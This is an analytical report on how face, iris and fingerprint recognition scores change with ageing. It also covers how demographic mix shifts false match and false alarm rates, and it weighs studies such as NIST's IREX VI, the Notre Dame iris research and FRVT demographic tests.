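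The findings on race are hard to use because the two studies contradict each other. Both found that scores on the Pinellas archive fell faster for one racial group, by about a fifth of the average decline, but that group is black people in the thesis and white people in the later paper. The thesis also counts 11,002 white and 7,004 black people in the archive, while the later paper describes the same archive as 61 per cent black, so one of them has probably swapped the labels.

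### Ageing against ordinary variation

Two pictures of one person taken on consecutive days also receive different scores against the same reference. In the Pinellas results, single photographs varied around a person's own trend line with a standard deviation equal to 4.6 years of average decline, so one photograph could lower a traveller's score as much as several years of ageing would. Elapsed time accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in people's scores around their own averages.

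Some of this scatter comes from differences in pose and picture quality. The average person's trend reached the threshold after 18.4 years with average pictures, 15.6 years when both pictures were one standard deviation less frontal than usual, and 23 years when both were unusually frontal. Deb and colleagues likewise found that allowing for picture quality extended the neural-network matcher's interval for 99 per cent of people from 5.5 to 8.5 years, but made no difference for the other matcher on the Pinellas archive.

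Changes in photography can also be mistaken for ageing. From 2003 the faces in the Pinellas mugshots were larger, with about 120 pixels between the eyes instead of about 100, apparently because the booking stations had begun to follow a photographic standard. Best-Rowden found that scores declined significantly more slowly after that date, so inconsistent pictures may have caused at least part of the earlier decline. An operator who changes cameras could likewise mistake the effect on its own logged scores for ageing.

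In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) held the photography constant by taking every picture in a fixed studio with the same lighting, background and position. The studio was at a test centre near Bonn, part of a project of the local university and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They enrolled 492 people, with an average age of about 31, who could drop in repeatedly over two and a half years. The longitudinal analysis used 2,476 sessions in which people had neutral expressions and no glasses.

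The main commercial matcher gives scores from 0 to 1, and no genuine comparison scored below the threshold of 0.755. All 24 false matches came from identical twins. Schulz and colleagues then subtracted each score from the score that the person's first picture received when compared with itself.

| Year since enrolment | Comparisons | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
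| First | 1,333 | −0.0093 | 0.0074 |
| Second | 475 | −0.0149 | 0.0078 |
| Third | 264 | −0.0155 | 0.0068 |

They conclude that scores fluctuate more from day to day than over the whole period. The table is consistent with this, since the average fell by only 0.006 between the first and third years, and the spread within each year was about 0.007. But that spread also includes lasting differences between people, so it does not measure day-to-day variation alone.

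Even the fall of 0.006 is probably an overestimate. At least a quarter of the first-year entries are exactly zero, so they seem to include enrolment pictures compared with themselves. Without that quarter, the first-year average would be −0.0124, and the fall to the third year would be only 0.003. Most of the apparent decline would then be the ordinary difference between any two photographs, even ones taken a day apart.

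The study also assumes that all participants follow the same trend by fitting a single line to everyone's scores, the method that failed with travellers A and B. The later figures come from the minority who kept returning. But for adults, the main finding is hard to doubt over a period of two or three years, because the changes are so small compared with the distance to the threshold. Scores from the three open-source matchers declined more steeply than those from the commercial ones, though the different score scales prevent an exact comparison.

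Schulz and colleagues also argue that the rate of decline fits the European Union's renewal rules for identity cards. Their figures can't establish this. If the average score kept falling by 0.003 a year, it would take about 75 years to reach 0.755. That projection isn't a sound basis for planning either, because a linear trend over three years of studio pictures is weak evidence of what scores will be at an airport in the tenth year.

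Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, measure the change in the template itself. They reduce each face to a string of 64 or 128 bits and count the bits that differ between two pictures of the same person. They fit a separate line for each of 566 people, and the median drift was 1.4 bits a decade for the short string and 2.6 bits for the long one, about 2 per cent of the string in both cases. The preprint is unreliable in places. Its introduction gives lower figures for the same drift, and the oldest people have the highest equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) in its text but the lowest in its table. It therefore can't show which age groups are most affected.

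### Teenagers ten years later

The Michigan State studies found that the age at which an adult enrolled made little difference. With the older matcher on the Pinellas archive, enrolling at 20 rather than 50 changed scores by about as much as five months of ageing. In the second archive, scores fell by 0.178 standard deviations a year for people who enrolled at 20 and by 0.149 for those who enrolled at 50. Neither archive had many people under 18, so these results can't be applied to faces that are still growing.

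NIST's balanced test of 3.8 million searches, described earlier, fills part of this gap. It uses photographs from border crossings, with 10 to 15 years between enrolment and search. In a June 2026 talk, Grother reported that the system missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males who had enrolled in their early teens and whose search photograph was taken ten years later. Accuracy was best for people who enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

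For comparison, NIST reported in 2019 that the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.1 per cent of searches in a gallery of 12 million when the portraits were good. The two tests used different algorithms, photographs and rules for counting a miss, so their miss rates can't be compared precisely. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the 2019 figure would not expect a system to miss one search in five for any group. If people enrolled as young teenagers made up 1 per cent of all searches, and half of them were female, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

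Males were easier to recognise than females except in the teenage years, when they were harder. The slides include no explanation, but one likely reason is that boys reach puberty later, so more of the change in their faces comes after enrolment.

The slides' headings attribute the figures of 15.5 and 22.3 per cent to an algorithm that Clearview AI, a US face-search company, submitted in February 2024. This attribution is provisional, because one slide also has a table labelled with the name of a different algorithm, trueface_000, and neither figure appears in that table. The general pattern is better supported, because Grother also shows higher error rates in teenagers for a Panasonic algorithm. He adds that some algorithms do much better than others.

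Beyond ten years after enrolment, a few more years affect miss rates less than the person's age at enrolment does. Grother says the Panasonic algorithm's miss rates rise slowly between 10 and 15 years. In the trueface_000 table, most rates rise by less than half over those five years, while the rates for different age groups differ several-fold. A young teenager's template has presumably lost much of its accuracy before the tenth year.

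An adult's photograph can remain usable for much longer. In one demonstration, NIST put a 2004 portrait of Grother in a gallery of 12 million other people, and a search with a 2021 photograph of him still returned the portrait first, with a high score. Grother includes a maximum age for the enrolled photograph among the conditions under which a face search will always succeed, but he gives it only as "X years". No single number would suit both a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old, or every algorithm.

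### Young children over short gaps

Ageing mostly affects the skin and soft tissue in adults, but in children the parts of the skull grow at different rates, which changes the proportions of the face. Bahmani and Schuckers (2022), in *Face Recognition In Children*, photographed 231 children aged 3 to 14 at local schools in the United States every six months, for up to three years. They kept the lighting, pose and expression as constant as they could. The table shows the percentage of genuine comparisons that each of four matchers accepted.

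| Matcher | FMR 0.1%, after 6 months | FMR 0.1%, after 3 years | FMR 0.01%, after 6 months | FMR 0.01%, after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 98.2 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 84.7 |
| ArcFace-Focal | 97.6 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 72.8 |
| ArcFace | 87.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 69.9 |
| Facenet-V1 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.4 |

Bahmani and Schuckers conclude from the MagFace results that recognition may be feasible for children over gaps of up to three years. That depends on how strict the threshold has to be. By the end of the three years, MagFace's rejection rate had risen from 1.8 to 5.1 per cent at an FMR of 0.1 per cent, and from 3.1 to 15.3 per cent at an FMR of 0.01 per cent. Only 135 of the children stayed for the full three years, and the rates do not change steadily from one session to the next, so small differences mean little.

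At both thresholds, Facenet-V1 accepted more genuine comparisons than ArcFace after six months but fewer after three years. At the stricter threshold, its lead of nearly five percentage points became a deficit of more than 26, so a school that tested both models for one term would have picked the one that aged worse.

A mixed-effects model of the same data allows the children's decline to be compared with that of adults. MagFace's score fell by 0.033 a year for children. For adults, it fell by 0.011 a year in mugshots taken up to five years apart and by 0.004 a year in everyday photographs spanning much longer gaps. The difference between the adult figures shows that the kind of photograph and the length of the gap affect the estimate, but the children's slope was the steepest for all three matchers modelled. Among the 3- to 14-year-olds, Bahmani and Schuckers found no effect of enrolment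 age that held across matchers and no significant effect of sex.

Controlled photographs improve the matching of children's faces, but acceptance rates still fall as the children age. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (Deb, Nain and Jain, 2017) tested the Facenet matcher on 919 children aged 2 to 18, whose photographs varied more in pose, lighting and expression than Bahmani and Schuckers' controlled pictures. At an FMR of 0.01 per cent, the matcher accepted 67.9 per cent of genuine comparisons after one year and 34.7 per cent after three. On the controlled pictures, it accepted 80.1 per cent after one year and 43.4 per cent after three. The fall over the two years was about as large with the controlled pictures, at 37 percentage points compared with 33. The two groups of children also differed in ethnicity, which may explain some of the difference in acceptance rates between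 the studies.

The youngest children's face templates can become outdated within six months. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* cites an earlier study by Best-Rowden and others of children from birth to the age of four, in which the software verified only 48 per cent of the children after six months at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent.

All these percentages assume a threshold that suits the children in the test. Deployed systems more often use one chosen for adults. Bahmani and Schuckers cite a test by Michalski and colleagues, who used more than three million photographs of children under 17 and a threshold that gave an FMR of 0.1 per cent among adults. For four-year-olds with a three-year gap between pictures, the software wrongly rejected 8.2 per cent of genuine comparisons and wrongly accepted 1.3 per cent of impostors, 13 times the intended rate.

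## The dispute over iris ageing, and what fingerprints show

Engineers long regarded the iris as the trait least likely to age. The cornea and eyelids protect it from the wear that fingertips and facial skin undergo. John Daugman's 1994 patent on iris recognition called its texture "essentially immutable over a person's life", and vendors promised that one enrolment would last a lifetime. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame disputed this, and NIST challenged their findings. Much of the argument was about which people and which scores were missing from each side's data. Anyone who tries to infer drift from the records of a running system faces the same problem.

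Iris software converts an image of the iris into a string of bits. It usually scores a comparison by Hamming distance, the share of compared bits that differ between two images. Two images of the same eye might have a distance of 0.13, while images of different eyes have a distance of about 0.5. A low score means a good match, and the system accepts anyone who scores at or below the threshold. If irises aged, scores for the same eye would rise over time.

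### The Notre Dame studies

In *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse* (2011), Baker, Bowyer and colleagues studied 6,797 images of 46 irises from 23 people, taken at the same studio between 2004 and 2008. One of the four authors worked at NIST. They compared pairs of images taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart. Over the longer gap, scores between different people's eyes hardly changed, but false rejections at a fixed threshold rose with all three algorithms tested.

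Fenker and Bowyer followed this with two studies that used a newer camera.

| Study | People | Longest interval | Rise in false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 23 | About 4 years | 40%, 70% or 150%, depending on the algorithm |
| Fenker and Bowyer, 2011 | 43 | About 2 years | 157% to 457%, depending on the algorithm and threshold |
| Fenker and Bowyer, 2012 | 322 | 3 years | 82% after two years, 153% after three |

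Newspapers reported the figure of 153 per cent, which is the increase in the FNMR from 9.6 to 24.3 per cent. The error rate was therefore already high for images taken a few months apart. Tabassi and colleagues also point out that the three-year comparison involved only 32 people, and the confidence interval for the increase ran from about 80 to 307 per cent.

In the first study, average scores were worse at the long interval for 34 of the 46 irises with all three algorithms, so a few unusual eyes could not have produced the result. But a change in the lighting or the camera would also affect most eyes, so Baker and colleagues had to rule out other causes. They checked every image for contact lenses and found that nobody had started or stopped wearing them. They also concluded that neither pupil size nor the condition of the camera could account for the rise.

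### A nearly flat trend at the border

IREX VI (Tabassi et al., 2013) relied mainly on logs from NEXUS, a Canadian programme whose paying members cross the border at iris kiosks. The logs held 5.7 million successful recognitions of about 350,000 people, but no images. Median scores stayed flat for up to nine years after enrolment.

The main estimate of individual change comes from a mixed-effects model, which gives each eye its own trend line. It covers 7,876 eyes (people, according to the study's summary) with at least 40 recognitions over at least four years. Their distances rose by 0.0000008 a day, or about 0.003 in ten years, while one person's scores typically vary by 0.04 from visit to visit. The average eye started at about 0.13, so at this rate it would take more than 400 years to reach the threshold of 0.27 and fail.

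The records for the 7,876 eyes can cover little more than five years, not the maximum of nine given in the summary, because all of these users enrolled on a camera that NEXUS introduced in mid-2007 and the logs end in 2012. The longer records belong to people who enrolled on an older camera. Their scores rose three to four times as fast, by up to 0.011 in ten years, and Tabassi and colleagues could not explain the difference. Even at that rate, an average eye in that group, which started near 0.17, would take about 90 years to reach the threshold.

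The average could stay flat even if a minority of people had eyes that changed quickly. To check for this, Tabassi and colleagues split each eye's record in half and tested whether the later scores were worse. About 1 per cent of 50,850 eyes had significantly worse scores in the second half, but chance alone would produce about that many at the 1 per cent significance level they used.

The individual trend lines are better evidence of a real minority, because more of them had extreme slopes than a bell curve would predict. The fastest rose by 0.00002 a day or more. At that rate, an eye would go from 0.13 to 0.27 in about 19 years. Disease or new contact lenses probably explain some of these cases. Many of the eyes still produced a good score near the end of the record, so the irises themselves were still recognisable.

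Practice makes the flat trend harder to interpret. Travellers who used a kiosk more than once a month had an average score of 0.129, compared with 0.154 for those who did so once a year or less. Regular users probably learn to open their eyes wide and stand at the right distance. That improvement could offset a small ageing effect, especially in a sample limited to the most practised travellers, those with at least 40 recognitions.

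### Pupil size and camera wear

Tabassi and colleagues also ran eight newer commercial algorithms on the Notre Dame images and broadly reproduced the rise in false rejections. They therefore accepted that the images matched less well over time, but disputed the cause.

Their explanation was pupil size. A wide pupil squeezes the iris into a narrower ring. Software rescales the ring to a standard width, but the tissue does not stretch that evenly, so two images with different pupil sizes match less well. In the collection from 2008 to 2010, pupils were generally narrower in the last year. Images from 2008 matched images from 2009 nearly as well as images from the same semester matched each other, but images from 2010 matched those from 2009 about as badly as they matched those from 2008. Steady ageing would have worsened matches over both years, not almost entirely over the second.

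In a 2015 reply to their critics, Tabassi's colleagues Grother, Matey and Quinn compared how quickly pupils narrowed in two datasets. In the Notre Dame studio, the median ratio of pupil to iris size fell by 0.09 between spring and autumn 2009. In the NEXUS logs, people's ratios fell by about 0.014 per decade. The drop at Notre Dame was therefore as large as six decades of ageing would cause. A change in lighting is the most likely reason, although nobody can confirm this without records of the light levels.

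Baker and colleagues had missed the effect because they averaged the changes in pupil size. If the ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in one pair of images and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, the average change is zero, but both pairs match badly. Fenker and Bowyer instead excluded pairs whose ratios differed by more than 0.1. Among the people photographed in both 2008 and 2010, this removed only 65 of the 2,097 images used for the two-year comparison, so most of the difference in pupil size remained.

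When Tabassi and colleagues adjusted each eye's scores for pupil size, the time trend in the 2008–2010 images largely disappeared. The adjustment worked less well for the 2004–2008 images. It may also have removed too much, because it did not include time as a separate cause. If eyes aged while their pupils narrowed, the adjustment would have attributed some of the effect of ageing to pupil size.

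In *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, slides for a 2014 conference, Bowyer fitted time and pupil difference together. The Notre Dame scores rose by 0.000035 a day when the model included only time, and by 0.000014 a day when it also included pupil difference. Bowyer presented this as a warning that correlated variables can make ageing look too small. But it also suggests that pupil size accounts for at least 60 per cent of the original trend. Some of the remainder may also come from pupils, since the relationship between pupil size and score is not linear.

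The warning about pupil size does not explain NIST's low estimate, because pupil size barely changed with time in the NEXUS logs. Grother (2014), in *Biometric Ageing*, reported that scores in these logs rose by an estimated 0.000001 a day when the model included pupil size, and showed no detectable rise when it did not. Including pupil size therefore made the estimated ageing effect larger.

Camera wear is a less likely explanation for the Notre Dame results. *Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, by Baker, Bowyer and colleagues, describes a test with a second, little-used camera of the same model. The researchers photographed 77 people in three sessions about two weeks apart, using the old camera in the first and third sessions and the little-used one in the second. If wear had altered the old camera's images, they should have matched the second camera's images noticeably less well than they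 matched each other. The researchers ruled out the camera as the cause.

Switching to a different model can affect scores much more than ageing does. In the NEXUS logs, scores were about 0.05 higher for people who had enrolled on the older model, because the kiosks used the newer one. That is more than four times the largest ten-year ageing estimate.

### Missing scores and missing travellers

Bowyer called on NIST to withdraw and redo IREX VI. One of his main objections was that the kiosks recorded only successful matches, so scores above the threshold never reached the logs. NIST also removed scores between 0.27 and 0.28 because the threshold had tightened over the years as more people enrolled. That step removed 571 people from the data.

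Cutting off the worst scores makes a rise in the average score look smaller. Suppose a traveller's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, the typical variation in the NEXUS logs, and the average rises by 0.02.

| Average score | Scores above 0.27, missing from the log | Rise in the logged average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.02% → 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 0.23 → 0.25 | 16% → 31% | 0.011 |

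The log shows the whole rise for the typical traveller, but only about half of it for someone near the threshold, whose rejections are increasing fastest. An analyst could therefore estimate average ageing quite accurately from these logs and still underestimate it in the people most at risk.

NIST's reply dealt mainly with the average ageing rate. When Bowyer and his colleague Estefan Ortiz cut off the Notre Dame scores at 0.27, their estimated rate fell only from 0.000035 to 0.00003 a day. An error of that proportion would add little to the uncertainty NIST had already stated. NIST also argued that anyone whose eyes had aged too much for the system to recognise would have had worsening scores before their last successful match.

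That is a reasonable answer for someone who crosses the border every month. But half the eyes enrolled on the newer camera had three recognitions or fewer, too few to reveal a trend. The main estimate excludes such users and covers only 7,876 eyes, 1.5 per cent of those in the logs. To be included, people also had to keep using the kiosks successfully for four years, which introduces survivorship bias. If the kiosks failed to recognise some travellers in the second year and those travellers returned to the staffed desks, the four-year group would look healthy because it excluded them. NIST also excluded people who enrolled but had no recorded recognition, and did not report how many there were. Comparing the last scores of people who stopped using the kiosks with those of similar people who continued would help to show how much this matters.

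Ortiz and Bowyer (2015) found further evidence of a group near the threshold in a larger version of the logs, with 8.9 million transactions. A kiosk allows up to three attempts and records only the successful one. Successful second attempts scored clearly worse than successful first ones, although the two should have scored about equally well if first attempts failed because of random accidents such as blinks. Some travellers evidently had a problem that persisted from one attempt to the next, like the goats described earlier. This does not establish that their eyes had aged, since a poor enrolment image would cause the same problem from the first day.

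NIST responded that a bad first attempt is irrelevant if the same eye matches seconds later, because the study concerned whether an iris can still be recognised. The extra attempts still matter to an operator, because a growing need for them would be an early sign of trouble.

Ortiz also objected that NIST had analysed left and right eyes together. The kiosks had changed how they used the right eye during the period, which altered its scores for reasons unrelated to ageing. But Tabassi and colleagues had already repeated the analysis with left eyes only, and found that the rate rose by no more than 0.00000005 a day.

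### Two meanings of ageing

The disagreement was partly about definitions, because NIST had narrowed ageing to irreversible changes and the University of Notre Dame kept the broader meaning. In *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging*, the university acknowledged that both sides could be right about the effects they had studied.

NIST's definition is better for deciding whether an iris can identify someone for decades. The broader definition is closer to what an operator experiences, because the gate rejects the traveller whether the iris or the lighting has changed. But the two causes need different remedies. Grother and co-authors argued in the reply that changing the lights could have produced the 153 per cent rise within minutes. If so, restoring the lights would help everyone, while re-enrolling people under the wrong lighting would create new mismatches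 later.

### Evidence from military records

In *Biometric Aging* (2014), Browning and Orlans tested iris ageing for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They used iris images that the US military had taken of detainees and base workers in Iraq and Afghanistan at irregular intervals. The military had also used fingerprints to link each person's records, so an eye that no longer matched could remain in the data.

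Researchers selected 14,218 people with at least three encounters over at least three years, and compared 182,008 pairs of images with two algorithms. Each algorithm rejected about 4 per cent of genuine pairs, with no upward trend over time. With one algorithm, pairs taken less than a year apart had a slightly higher error rate than those taken five to six years apart, although the longest interval had few comparisons.

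These results weaken the argument that NIST found little ageing only because the NEXUS logs lacked failed matches. However, they are not wholly independent of IREX VI, which also included a study of military images and found no rise in misses over five years. Browning and Orlans removed images that were blurred or showed eyes largely covered by lids or lashes, so an older person's drooping eyelid might have been excluded as a bad photograph instead of counted as a change with age. Images that the cameras rejected on the spot never reached the dataset.

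Selection can also raise the failure rate at short intervals. Images of the same person taken on the same day failed to match 6 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that operators retook pictures that they could see were poor. Browning and Orlans left out same-day pairs, which would have made recognition appear to improve with time.

Other studies mostly support a small average effect in adults. According to NIST's reply, Mehrotra and colleagues reanalysed the Notre Dame images and attributed the extra rejections mainly to blur, noise, covered irises and pupil size. Gentric found no discernible worsening in up to seven years of logs from British airport gates. Czajka found worse scores over intervals of up to nine years, but the scores changed less after the second year than before it, and Czajka acknowledged that pupil size might have contributed. NIST counted six groups, including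 itself, that found little sign of permanent change, and only one, Notre Dame, that claimed compelling evidence of ageing that other factors could not explain. However, NIST is a party to the dispute, and the studies vary greatly in size and quality.

Ortiz and Bowyer did not concede, and Identity Week's *Iris aging pitfalls in studying big data from operational scenarios* (2016) describes a further paper in which they argued that a large dataset does not necessarily suit the question. They were right about that, and the NEXUS logs are weakest for people who rarely used the kiosks or gave up on them. But for adults who keep using a system, the evidence supports NIST's view that any average change in the iris over five to nine years is small compared with the distance to the threshold.

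### Fingerprints: lower scores, steady accuracy

Researchers agree more readily that fingerprint scores decline. The ridge pattern lasts, but skin dries out and scars. *The Impact of Template Aging* (Praprotnik, 2016) reviews two studies from 2005. In the first, which covered 6,000 people over three years, scores declined slightly for the right index finger but not for the left. In the second, which used a German federal police database, false rejections doubled over ten years.

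Yoon and Jain (2015) applied the mixed-effects approach to the fingerprints of 15,597 people whom the Michigan State Police had arrested repeatedly. Deb and colleagues note in their own study of faces that the genuine scores for these fingerprints fell over time. However, accuracy at operational thresholds held steady for up to 12 years, the longest period in the data.

Both findings can be true because a falling score causes an error only when it crosses the threshold. Fingerprint scores usually measure similarity, so a higher score means a closer match. If genuine scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by one standard deviation over the years, the drop causes new errors only for people who started less than one standard deviation above the threshold.

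| Average distance above the threshold at enrolment | FNMR at enrolment | FNMR after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | 0.003% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The error rate in the top row has risen about a hundredfold but is still only three in 100,000 attempts. A doubling such as the one in the German database is therefore hard to judge without knowing the starting rate. As with faces, the same loss matters far more to people who start near the threshold.

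### Infants, manual workers and old people

We can't tell from the police records how well fingerprints work for infants. A baby's ridges are so fine that a standard reader, at 500 pixels per inch, may not separate them. Jain and colleagues tested young children's fingerprints with both a standard reader and one that captures 1,270 pixels per inch.

For children enrolled after their first birthday, the standard reader was nearly 100 per cent accurate over a gap of 12 months. The finer reader worked for children enrolled from six months of age, with about 98.9 per cent accuracy over a gap of six months, so roughly one comparison in 90 failed. The face software described earlier did far worse with young children over the same gap, although the two tests used different children and conditions. The fingerprint results cover a year at most and exclude babies enrolled before six months of age.

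Manual work can wear ridges down, and dry skin or arthritis can make it harder for an old person to give a clear print. These people may therefore start close to the threshold. The Michigan average is a poor guide to their failure rate because it comes from people arrested repeatedly, whose prints an officer took. A pensioner or bricklayer using an unattended reader has nobody to clean the sensor or guide the finger.

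The FNMR also leaves out attempts in which the reader cannot obtain a usable print. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of attempts by manual workers, and the software wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the prints obtained. The FNMR is 3 per cent, but the total failure rate is 5 + 0.95 × 3, or about 7.9 per cent. If the workers' ridges wear down further, more attempts may fail before any comparison. The FNMR could then stay the same, or even fall, because the worst prints drop out of the calculation.

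## False matches when the mix of users changes

Ageing mainly causes false rejections. False matches can multiply when a system starts serving different people, even if nobody has aged and the operator has not changed the software or threshold.

### One threshold, several false match rates

A single threshold gives two groups the same false match rate (FMR) only if their impostor scores are equally likely to reach it. Suppose one group's impostor scores follow a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 10, as in the first section's example. A threshold of 70 then gives an FMR of about 1 in 32,000. If a second group's impostor scores centre on 38 with the same standard deviation, its FMR at that threshold is about 1 in 1,500, 22 times as high. A shift of less than one standard deviation has such a large effect because false matches come from the far end of the curve, where a small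 shift greatly changes the share of scores above the threshold.

NIST explains that a group's scores can shift in this way if the developer's training photographs include too few people from that group. Training adjusts a network until its templates separate the people in those photographs. If few of them are West African, training does little to refine the features that distinguish one West African face from another, and the templates of different West African people end up close together. NIST adds that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalise false match rates between groups.

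Gaps in false non-match rate (FNMR) depend more on the photography. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a fixed camera can catch very tall or very short people at an angle. Better lighting or an adjustable camera can narrow these gaps, but it can't make an algorithm better at telling two similar faces apart. Poor photographs may widen or narrow the gaps in false match rate (FMR), depending on the algorithm, and NIST says this needs more study.

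### The size of the differences

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings. False match rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

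This contrast arises partly because false matches are so rare. In the bell-curve example, a shift of 8 points multiplied the FMR by 22. If genuine scores fell by the same 8 points, an FNMR of 2.3 per cent would rise to 11.5 per cent, a factor of only 5.

On the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were two to five times as high as men's, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. But several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

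The Chinese results support the training-data explanation, since developers in China probably train on more East Asian faces. However, Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and scarcity may not explain everything. The difference between women and men appeared across algorithms and datasets, so for scarcity to explain it, women would have to be scarce in most developers' training data.

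Groups had no such stable ranking for false non-matches. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest false non-match rates. In the border photographs, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The police had used a setup designed to produce good pictures of people of all races, while border officers had less time and less control over conditions. Even the mugshot result might not be due to race, because the time between photographs could have differed between groups. A different camera, or older photographs for one group, can therefore change which group a system rejects most often.

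The two error rates can also differ between groups in opposite directions. Grother and colleagues cite tests by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators in which African Americans had more false matches than white people but fewer false non-matches. This would happen if an algorithm gave higher scores to all comparisons within a group, whether or not the images came from the same person. An operator who counted only false non-matches would conclude that the system served African Americans better.

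### Figures from 2026

In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed false match rates for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. Its threshold was set for an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000. Each row of the table gives the rate for comparisons between different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
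| Men aged 20 to 35, Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, Japan | 1 in 3,700 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Women aged 20 or under, Kenya | 1 in 200 |
| Women over 65, Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

The false match rate for the Ghanaian men is about 15 times that for the Polish men. Another slide gives a rate of 1 in 16,000 for the Polish men, which would make the ratio about 10. At a passport gate, a random person of the same age and nationality as the owner of a stolen document would be 10 to 15 times as likely to get through if the owner were one of the Ghanaian men as if he were one of the Polish men.

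Every rate in the table is higher than the overall figure of 1 in 33,000, presumably because that figure also covers pairs of people who look less alike. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing impostors by age, sex and race, rather than at random, raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. A buyer therefore needs to know which pairs of people were compared to produce a quoted false match rate.

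Mix shift can raise the overall FMR, just as it raises the rate of false rejections. Suppose each of a gate's users has either the Ghanaian or the Polish FMR, and impostors always come from the same group as the person they impersonate. If the share of users with the Ghanaian rate grows from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall FMR rises from about 1 in 9,800 to 1 in 2,900.

A population's false match rate (FMR) can rise just because its members get older. Among the Nigerian women, when both women were in the same age group, the FMR was about 1 in 850 at ages 20 to 35, 1 in 650 at 35 to 50, 1 in 290 at 50 to 65 and 1 in 72 over 65. When one woman was between 50 and 65 and the other was over 65, it was about 1 in 210. Re-enrolling a woman over 65 to replace a photograph from her early sixties should therefore reduce false rejections, but it could also make her about three times as likely to falsely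 match another woman over 65. The figures compare different women at one time, so they only suggest what would happen as the same women aged.

The leading algorithms had changed by NIST's September 2026 update, the one in which, as Singal reported, demographic differences persisted.

### From one comparison to a search

When a system searches a gallery, the mix of people in the gallery matters as well as the mix of people it searches for. The first section's formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR) needs extending to allow for this. A search for someone who is not in the gallery avoids a false alarm only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. Independent comparisons do so with probability (1 − FMR)^N, which gives

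FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the FPIR is close to N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false alarms.

In practice the FMR depends on who is compared with whom. Write n_j for the number of gallery members from group j, and FMR_ij for the rate at which people from groups i and j falsely match. The same reasoning gives the false alarm rate for someone from group i:

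FPIR_i = 1 − Π_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j).

The symbol Π_j means that the terms for all the groups are multiplied together. Matches between people from distant regions are often rare enough to leave out. With the Innovatrics algorithm, a Ghanaian and a Polish man falsely matched at most about once in a million comparisons. But Ghanaian and Liberian men did so about once in 3,000, so neighbouring countries can't be treated as separate groups. If only matches within the group count, the formula becomes

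FPIR_i = 1 − (1 − FMR_ii)^(n_i).

In a hypothetical gallery of 500 people, group A has the Polish men's FMR of 1 in 24,000, group B has the Ghanaian men's FMR of 1 in 1,550, and the two groups never match each other. If B makes up 10 per cent of the gallery, a visitor from B has 50 chances of a false match, and the false alarm rate is 1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^50, or about 3.2 per cent. At 50 per cent, the visitor has 250 chances, and the rate is 14.9 per cent. The table also varies B's share of the visitors, none of whom are in the gallery.

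| What changes | B's share of gallery | B's share of visitors | FPIR for B | FPIR for A | Overall FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (at launch) | 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Visitors only | 10% | 50% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Gallery only | 50% | 10% | 14.9% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 14.9% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The overall false alarm rate quadruples when both shares rise, although either change alone adds only about half a percentage point. The algorithm, the threshold and the size of the gallery stay the same throughout. A change in the gallery alone is particularly easy to miss, because the overall rate barely rises while the rate for B more than quadruples.

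A real watchlist would need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms manageable. That would lower all the rates, but as long as false alarms are rare, five times as many gallery members from B would still produce about five times as many false alarms for visitors from B.

This kind of mix shift can look like within-group decay. The split from the section on averages, applied to the first and last rows, attributes 3.0 points of the increase to mix shift and 2.9 to changes within groups. The chance that any two people falsely match has not changed, but the second figure might lead an operator to look for ageing templates or a faulty camera. To tell mix shift from decay, the operator needs to compare one-to-one false match rates as well as false alarm rates.

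### Reading a table of false alarms

NIST's search test shows how much the gallery affects false alarm rates. The gallery holds border photographs of about 350,000 adults from four regions, with very unequal numbers in each group. In examples NIST gives, the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Because the group sizes differ so much, these figures don't show that the software had ten times as much trouble with East Asian women as with West African women.

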